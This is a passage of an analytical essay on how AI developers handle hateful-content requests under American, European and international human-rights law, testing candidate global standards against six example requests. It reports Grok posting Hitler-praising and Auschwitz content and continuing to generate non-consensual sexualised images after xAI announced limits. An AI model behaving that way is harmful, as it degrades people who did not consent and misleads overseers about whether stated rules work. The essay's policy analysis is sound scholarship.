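xAI has both tightened and loosened its limits on Grok's speech. It deleted the Hitler posts and the Auschwitz post for everyone, including Americans who could lawfully have read them. Public outrage explains the deletion of the Hitler posts at least as well as law does, since xAI removed them before Poland wrote to Brussels. Before the Auschwitz post was deleted, the Auschwitz Memorial had protested and French officials had threatened legal action, and no published evidence shows how much each influenced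 the decision. The return of the "politically incorrect" instruction in Grok 4 loosened the worldwide rule again.

xAI has also made a version that depends on local law, though not for hate speech. In January 2026 it announced that it had stopped Grok from making images of people in revealing clothes only where such images were illegal, according to Reuters' *La Virginie et l'Oregon poursuivent SpaceX d'Elon Musk*. Reuters found in early February that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people after users had told it that they did not consent. The case proves that xAI can write a rule around national law, and also that announcing one is no evidence that it works.

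In May 2026, X promised the British regulator Ofcom that it would review suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average when users report it through a special British form, and that it would review at least 85% of these reports within 48 hours. X met both targets in its first quarterly report, but Ofcom remained concerned about how effectively X removed illegal content. The promise covers posts that users report, so it could apply to something Grok posted without changing what Grok writes.

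There is little sign that American or European law has changed how the other developers restrict hateful content. OpenAI's broad worldwide ban gives European regulators little reason to demand a local version, and the American order has not led OpenAI to announce that it will remove the ban. Between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's and Google's models became more willing to write controversial posts, but the newer models in that comparison were released before Trump signed the order. Earlier political pressure from the new administration could have contributed, as could user complaints about needless refusals.

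For now, the companies' own rules mostly determine how their models handle hateful requests, and the law most clearly affects the company with the loosest rules. OpenAI's first risk assessment under the Digital Services Act may provide better evidence of the law's influence on a stricter company, if it records a change in how ChatGPT handles such requests and whether that change applies outside the European Union.

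## Candidates for a standard tied to no single jurisdiction

A developer that did not want to apply American or European law worldwide could look for a rule on hateful content that is not tied to any one country. The most developed candidate is international human-rights law, which more than 170 states have accepted through the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Other candidates combine national laws, switch between them, leave the choice to users, or separate explaining an opinion from promoting it. Each has to determine how a model handles the same six requests: the denial essay (A), the expulsion leaflet (B), the school leaflet (C), the camps list (D), the attack message (E) and the history lesson (F).

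### What the Covenant protects and what it forbids

Article 19 of the Covenant protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart ideas of all kinds. A state may restrict it only through a clear law, only to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals, and only as far as necessary. This test closely resembles the proportionality test under the European Convention. Article 20(2) also requires states to outlaw the advocacy of hatred based on nationality, race or religion when it amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence".

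The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 independent experts, interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its *General comment No. 34* (2011) is in some respects stricter with governments than the Strasbourg Court is. A state must show a "direct and immediate connection" between the words and the threat. The Committee does not recognise a margin of appreciation, the latitude that helped Britain in *Handyside* and France in *Soulas*. It rejects blasphemy laws unless the speech amounts to incitement under Article 20(2), and it requires every ban under Article 20 to pass the Article 19 test as well.

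### Holocaust denial under the Covenant

In 1990, the Holocaust denier Robert Faurisson told a French magazine that he did not believe in "magic gas chambers", which he called a "dishonest fabrication". French courts convicted him under the Gayssot Act, and he complained to the UN Human Rights Committee.

In *Faurisson v. France* (1996), the UN Human Rights Committee found no violation. It reasoned that Faurisson's statements could strengthen antisemitic feeling, and that his conviction protected the Jewish community's right to live free from fear of an atmosphere of antisemitism. Its reasoning on necessity was thin. It cited a French minister's view that Holocaust denial was the main vehicle for antisemitism, and said that nothing in the file undermined the government's position.

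The Committee declined to judge the Gayssot Act in general, and several members expressed doubts about it in separate opinions. Elizabeth Evatt and David Kretzmer wrote that the Act seemed to forbid even honest research, because guilt did not depend on the author's intent or the text's tendency to incite. They accepted the conviction because Faurisson had singled out Jewish historians and implied that Jews had invented the gas chambers for their own purposes. Rajsoomer Lallah objected that parliament had decided in advance that denial is always antisemitic, a question he thought judges should decide.

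Fifteen years later, in the general comment, the Committee wrote that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the Covenant. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021), in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, reads this as confining *Faurisson* to its facts. On that reading, a state may punish a denial essay that accuses Jews of inventing the genocide, but not one that is merely wrong about the past. The Covenant therefore differs from both American law, which protects both essays, and German law, which punishes both.

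### The Rabat test applied to the expulsion leaflet

Article 20(2) does not specify when hatred becomes incitement. The UN's human rights office held workshops on this question in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago. In October 2012, experts meeting in Rabat adopted a plan, published in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), that includes a six-factor test. According to a one-page version from Faith4Rights (2022), a statement should count as a crime only if it satisfies all six factors.

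The table applies the factors to a user's request for an election leaflet calling on the country to expel everyone of a certain religion.

| Factor | What a court would ask | What a model can judge from the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Did conditions at the time make discrimination, hostility or violence likely? | A little, if the user names the country. The model may know its history but not the mood in the town. |
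| Speaker | What standing does the speaker have with this audience? | Usually nothing. A party leader and a bored teenager can send the same request. |
| Intent | Did the speaker mean to incite the audience? Recklessness is not enough. | Partly. The user wants a persuasive leaflet, but it could be a prop for a film. |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative is the text, and how does it argue? | Almost everything, because the model writes it. |
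| Extent | How public was it, and how many people did it reach? | Partly. Election leaflets are public, but the user could print fifty or half a million. |
| Likelihood, including imminence | Was there a reasonable probability that it would produce action against the group? | Almost nothing, because no voter has read it. |

A model can therefore judge only one of the Rabat plan's six factors, content, with confidence. If it treats the other five as absent, the leaflet never meets the test and the model writes it for everyone, as American law would allow. If it presumes they are present, it refuses on content alone. A developer has to choose a presumption, and the Rabat plan doesn't supply one because it addresses courts, which can hear witnesses.

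It is also doubtful that a draft falls under Article 20(2). Under the definitions the plan recommends, "advocacy" requires an intention to promote hatred publicly, and "incitement" means creating an imminent risk to members of the group. A text that only the user has read creates no such risk. A developer could reply that a refusal is much milder than a prison sentence, so a lower threshold may be reasonable. The plan also recognises speech that deserves only a civil or administrative penalty, and speech that raises concerns about tolerance but deserves no penalty. But the six factors were meant for crimes, so they don't indicate how much lower the threshold for a refusal may be.

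If a well-known candidate distributed the leaflet during a tense election, it would probably meet the test, since it urges discrimination against a religious group and the candidate could influence a large audience. The same leaflet from a candidate with no following might not meet the test's likelihood requirement.

The camps list might fail for that reason too, although a state could still try to restrict it under Article 19 to protect the rights of Christians. The school leaflet is outside Article 20(2), which does not mention sexual orientation, but Article 19 might allow a restriction. In *Ross v. Canada* (2000), the Committee let a school board move a teacher out of the classroom over publications hostile to Jews, to protect Jewish pupils. A mild leaflet from a stranger on the pavement would be a much weaker case for restriction. The history lesson is protected. States may ban the attack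 message whoever is inside the building, and must ban it if it incites violence through national, racial or religious hatred.

### The case for applying human-rights law to companies

David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, proposed in a 2018 report that internet companies write human-rights standards into their own rules. This would have been a significant change because, as Lawfare pointed out at the time, most companies did not base their rules on any single body of law. Kaye called the existing system "platform law" and complained that it lacked clarity, consistency, accountability and remedy, according to the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report of the Special Rapporteur*.

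He also thought the change would help companies resist governments. WITNESS's *New United Nations Report Calls on Companies to Take a Human Rights* (2018) quotes his argument that a company that applies human-rights standards throughout its operations "will stand on firmer ground" when it asks states to respect them. If Thailand demanded that a chatbot stop writing satire about its king, a developer that followed the Covenant could reply that Thailand had joined the treaty and that the Committee has criticised laws against insulting monarchs, whereas a developer with only house rules could just say that it preferred not to comply.

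The Oversight Board makes the same argument about AI models. It relies on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding framework from 2011, under which companies facing conflicting requirements should look for ways to honour internationally recognised rights. The Board wants developers to publish how they respond to government demands and to tell users whether a law, a company policy or government pressure caused a refusal, and in which jurisdiction. This is considerably more than OpenAI promises in its notices about local law.

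Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, who preferred the Covenant to the First Amendment as a global benchmark, add that Google, Anthropic and Meta have explicitly committed themselves to human-rights law, so critics can hold them to that commitment. In May 2025, free-expression officials from the UN, Europe, the Americas and Africa jointly called for AI design to be based on human-rights law. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows exactly how rules made for public speech apply to private, back-and-forth conversations.

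### The case against

Douek proposes a practical test, which asks whether a company's lawyer, after consulting human-rights law, would feel compelled to adopt a policy the company would not otherwise have adopted. She thinks the lawyer usually would not in hard cases. While Facebook still allowed Holocaust denial, another scholar, Evelyn Aswad, argued that human-rights law could have given the company the justification it was struggling to find. Facebook then banned denial under public pressure. It could have cited the general comment for its old policy and *Faurisson* for its new one.

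Regional systems add to the uncertainty because they differ on blocking speech before publication. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed orders that make platforms filter out copies of an illegal post, while the American Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among states in the Americas, generally forbids censorship before publication. Brenda Dvoskin, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why International Human Rights Law Cannot Replace Content Moderation* (2019), concludes that Article 19 is compatible with both approaches. The difference matters for chatbots because a refusal always comes before publication, though it is a weaker restraint than a filter that blocks a finished post.

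The United States has never accepted Article 20, the part of the Covenant that matters most here. When it ratified the treaty in 1992, it entered a reservation that the article does not require or authorise restrictions on speech protected by the American Constitution. Other countries have reservations too, and Theodor Meron, a judge in the appeal over Rwandan media that had incited genocide, wrote in 2007 that the number and extent of these reservations showed "profound disagreement" among states. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the article itself, fearing that companies told to respect a supposed right to be free of hate speech could ban a wide range of opinions.

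The Covenant was written for states, which causes a different problem. A company in California mostly cannot gather intelligence, as a government can, on whether a leaflet threatens public order. Unlike a state, it also has a product to design. A homework assistant for eight-year-olds should refuse a great deal that no government could ban, and Douek finds little in human-rights law to settle how far a company may go in shaping its own service. Courts under the Covenant look at one restriction at a time, whereas a developer knows that its model will make mistakes in millions of conversations and has to decide whether the model should err toward writing too much or refusing too much.

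She also suggests that companies may adopt the standard for its prestige, since they would have to change little if it permits most of what they already do. Facebook said it had grounded its rules in human-rights law, but researchers who watched its staff write them did not see anyone refer to a specific human-rights norm.

German lawyers also struggle to predict the outcome of incitement cases, so indeterminacy alone is not a decisive objection to human-rights law. It does settle some questions. It gives no support to a chatbot's refusing to criticize a head of state or mock a religious doctrine, both of which many governments punish. Douek herself accepts that it may be the "least-worst option". But a developer that adopted it would still have to make most of the decision itself on the expulsion leaflet and the milder denial essay.

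### Refusing what every country bans, or what any country bans

The next table shows what a chatbot would do under some other candidate standards if the user said they meant to publish the text. "Explains" means the chatbot describes the arguments and their flaws but does not write the piece.

| Request | Only what every country bans | Whatever any country bans | Law of the user's country: Ohio | Law of the user's country: Munich | Explain but don't advocate |
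|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Denial essay | Writes | Refuses | Writes | Refuses | Explains |
| B. Expulsion leaflet | Writes | Refuses | Writes | Probably refuses | Explains |
| C. School leaflet | Writes | Probably refuses | Writes | Probably writes if mild | Depends on which views are listed |
| D. Camps list | Writes | Refuses | Writes | Refuses | Explains |
| E. Attack message | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
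| F. History lesson | Writes | May refuse | Writes | Writes | Writes |

A shared minimum would cover little speech, though it seems fair because nobody has to accept another country's ban. According to OHCHR, the workshops before the Rabat Plan of Action found that many countries had no ban on incitement to hatred, and that those with one defined it in different ways. The minimum would therefore be limited to direct incitement to crimes such as assault, and to genocide, which a 1948 convention requires states to punish. Among the large developers, xAI comes closest to this standard on hateful content.

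The first column of the table is identical to the column for Ohio because the most permissive country always sets a shared minimum, and for hateful speech that country is usually the United States. Adding ten more countries with strict laws would not change the column. A developer that adopted this rule to avoid favouring any jurisdiction would in practice be applying American law.

Refusing whatever any country bans has the opposite effect. Hardly anyone defends this rule as an ideal, but a company moves closer to it each time it applies its strictest market's rule to everybody, which Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission warned against. The rule would block both sides of an argument. Some European countries punish harsh attacks on gay people, and Russia punishes material that presents gay relationships favourably, so the chatbot would refuse both the school leaflet and the leaflet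 written in reply. It would also refuse jokes about the Thai king. It might refuse the history lesson too, because Russia's media regulator took action against *Novaya Gazeta* for quoting a nationalist manifesto critically.

A developer could count only the laws of democracies. It would then need to decide which countries are democracies, a political judgement it would have to defend to the governments it left out.

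### Local versions

A chatbot that follows the law of each user's country avoids imposing one country's rule on another. Kolt and colleagues suggest doing this by combining a location signal with instructions in the system prompt. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, whom Douek quotes, had earlier seen "very little to say in favor of a single global rule" for internet speech, because countries' attitudes reflect real differences in culture and history. When a company complies with a law that falls short of human-rights standards, the Oversight Board also prefers that it block the content in that country rather than remove it everywhere.

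The rule is hardest to apply when the user and the audience are in different places. A user in Ohio who wants a Holocaust-denial leaflet for a rally in Leipzig would get it, and could commit a crime by handing it out there. A user in Germany could also get around the rule with software that hides their location. The model would also have to apply the law correctly, and in tests by Korre and colleagues, supplying the text of a statute did not reliably help.

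Local versions fail more seriously under governments that punish dissent, where they would deny protest leaflets to the people with most reason to write them. A developer could check each local law against the Covenant and ignore the laws that fail, but Germany's ban on Holocaust denial shows how awkward that would be. As Douek points out, Germany cannot use Strasbourg judgments to excuse a departure from the Covenant, yet under the Guiding Principles companies should obey local law. She suggests that Germany may be one of the easier cases because of its history. That is sensible, but a model could not derive it from either document.

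### User and deployer settings

A developer could let people set their own threshold instead of choosing one for them. OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that each user should be able to customise its AI within limits defined by society. *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, proposed a similar layered arrangement in which users adjust a model within limits set by governments and by the company that provides it.

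Some companies already let users or businesses adjust part of the standard. xAI's terms, as Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues quote them, link Grok's coarse language partly to the features a user selects. Businesses can redefine "hate" in Llama Guard. OpenAI, however, does not let anyone switch off its ban on hateful content.

With a permissive setting, a user would get answers to requests A to D, and with a strict one, perhaps to none of them. The model would refuse to write the attack message under any setting, and would give the history lesson under all but the strictest. Settings work well when the person choosing is also the person affected. Someone who finds slurs distressing can avoid them, and a museum can let its staff collect ten pieces of Nazi propaganda without a commentary after each one.

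If the expulsion leaflet harms anyone, it harms people other than its author. Waldron's Muslim father sees the poster whatever setting its author chose, and had no say in that choice. Settings also leave the original problem unsolved in two ways. Many users never change a default, so the developer's choice still decides what they get, and the "limits defined by society" depend on which society is meant. If it is American society, the outer limit is American, and if it is the user's own, this is the local-law rule with user settings added.

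### Explaining any view but advocating only some

A chatbot could answer every question about an opinion and still decline to promote certain opinions. OpenAI's Model Spec comes close to this standard. Most models in the 2025 tests also leaned this way on milder subjects, where they supplied arguments more readily than posts. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* suggests that companies may be more sensitive to requests that a user could act on and that might reach a wide public.

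This approach suits the denial essay well. A worried parent learns what deniers claim and why historians reject it, while the person with the rally gets no help writing his leaflet. The approach also fits the Covenant's wording fairly well, because Article 20(2) covers advocacy rather than knowledge of hateful ideas.

However, a user can easily turn an explanation into advocacy. A good explanation of the case for expelling a religious group contains most of the text needed for a leaflet, and the user can delete the paragraph of objections. The restriction would therefore hardly affect fluent writers and would most affect people who write with difficulty or in a second language.

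Somebody also has to decide which opinions the chatbot will not advocate. The school leaflet shows this because millions of religious conservatives hold the view it expresses and millions of other people consider it an attack. A developer could avoid the charge of viewpoint discrimination by declining all advocacy, including leaflets for gay rights and lower bus fares. That rule would be even-handed, but it would remove one of the most ordinary uses of a writing tool and hurt campaigners who cannot afford a copywriter more than established parties.

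### Whether a fair standard has to be neutral

These failures have a common source, which is that any rule for handling the denial essay depends on a disputed view. A rule that allows the essay rests on the American view that nobody in authority should rank opinions, while a rule that refuses it rests on the view that some opinions attack other people's standing in society. Explaining the essay's claims without writing it is a compromise that has its own supporters and opponents. A developer can't avoid taking a position, because its model will do something when it receives the request.

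Drawing on research on language, Berezin and colleagues similarly argue that everyone who builds a toxic-speech detector chooses which norms to apply, usually without admitting it, and should declare the choice. In some settings profanity signals friendship, while in others mild disrespect towards an elder or a religious figure does more damage than swearing.

Human-rights law isn't neutral either. The UN Human Rights Committee requires that limits on speech to protect morals rest on principles "not deriving exclusively from a single tradition", but drawing on several traditions doesn't make the limits neutral. People can also emphasize different parts of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Future of Free Speech used human-rights law as its benchmark when it ranked six jurisdictions by how well they protect speech in AI. It placed the United States first and the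 European Union second, even though the United States rejects the duty in Article 20 of the Covenant to prohibit incitement to hatred. A group that gave Article 20 more weight could use the same treaty and rank the European Union above the United States.

One reply is that a standard can be fair without being neutral. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that people with deep and lasting disagreements can share basic political rules if each side justifies them with reasons that the others could reasonably accept. Rawls was writing about the institutions of a democratic state, but the idea also applies to an AI developer's rule on hate speech. The developer would have to publish its reason for the rule, apply the rule equally to leaflets about Christians and Muslims, and give people who disagree a way to challenge it.

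A standard tied to no single jurisdiction would exclude some reasons, such as the German Constitutional Court's appeal to the country's Nazi past, which has little force for a user in Nairobi. Waldron's argument about people's social standing applies more widely, since almost any group is a vulnerable minority somewhere. The American distrust of whoever gets to decide which opinions are dangerous also applies more widely, particularly when a handful of companies make that decision for more than a billion people. People can reasonably accept both arguments and still disagree about how much weight each deserves.

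Broad acceptance could support a standard when arguments don't settle the question, but it is hard to establish. Governments, not their citizens, joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. Developers can also ask the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, had about 1,000 people help draft principles for a model, but all were Americans. Unfair rules can also have wide support, as blasphemy laws do in some countries, so acceptance can't replace the reasons for a standard.

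There are good reasons to refuse the attack message and to write the history lesson, and both choices are widely accepted. No rule on the denial essay, the expulsion leaflet or the school leaflet is as widely accepted, so a developer's rule on those requests depends much more on the reasons the developer gives for it. The hate-speech policies that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues audited do not clearly include any reasons, so a user who disagrees with a refusal has little to argue against.
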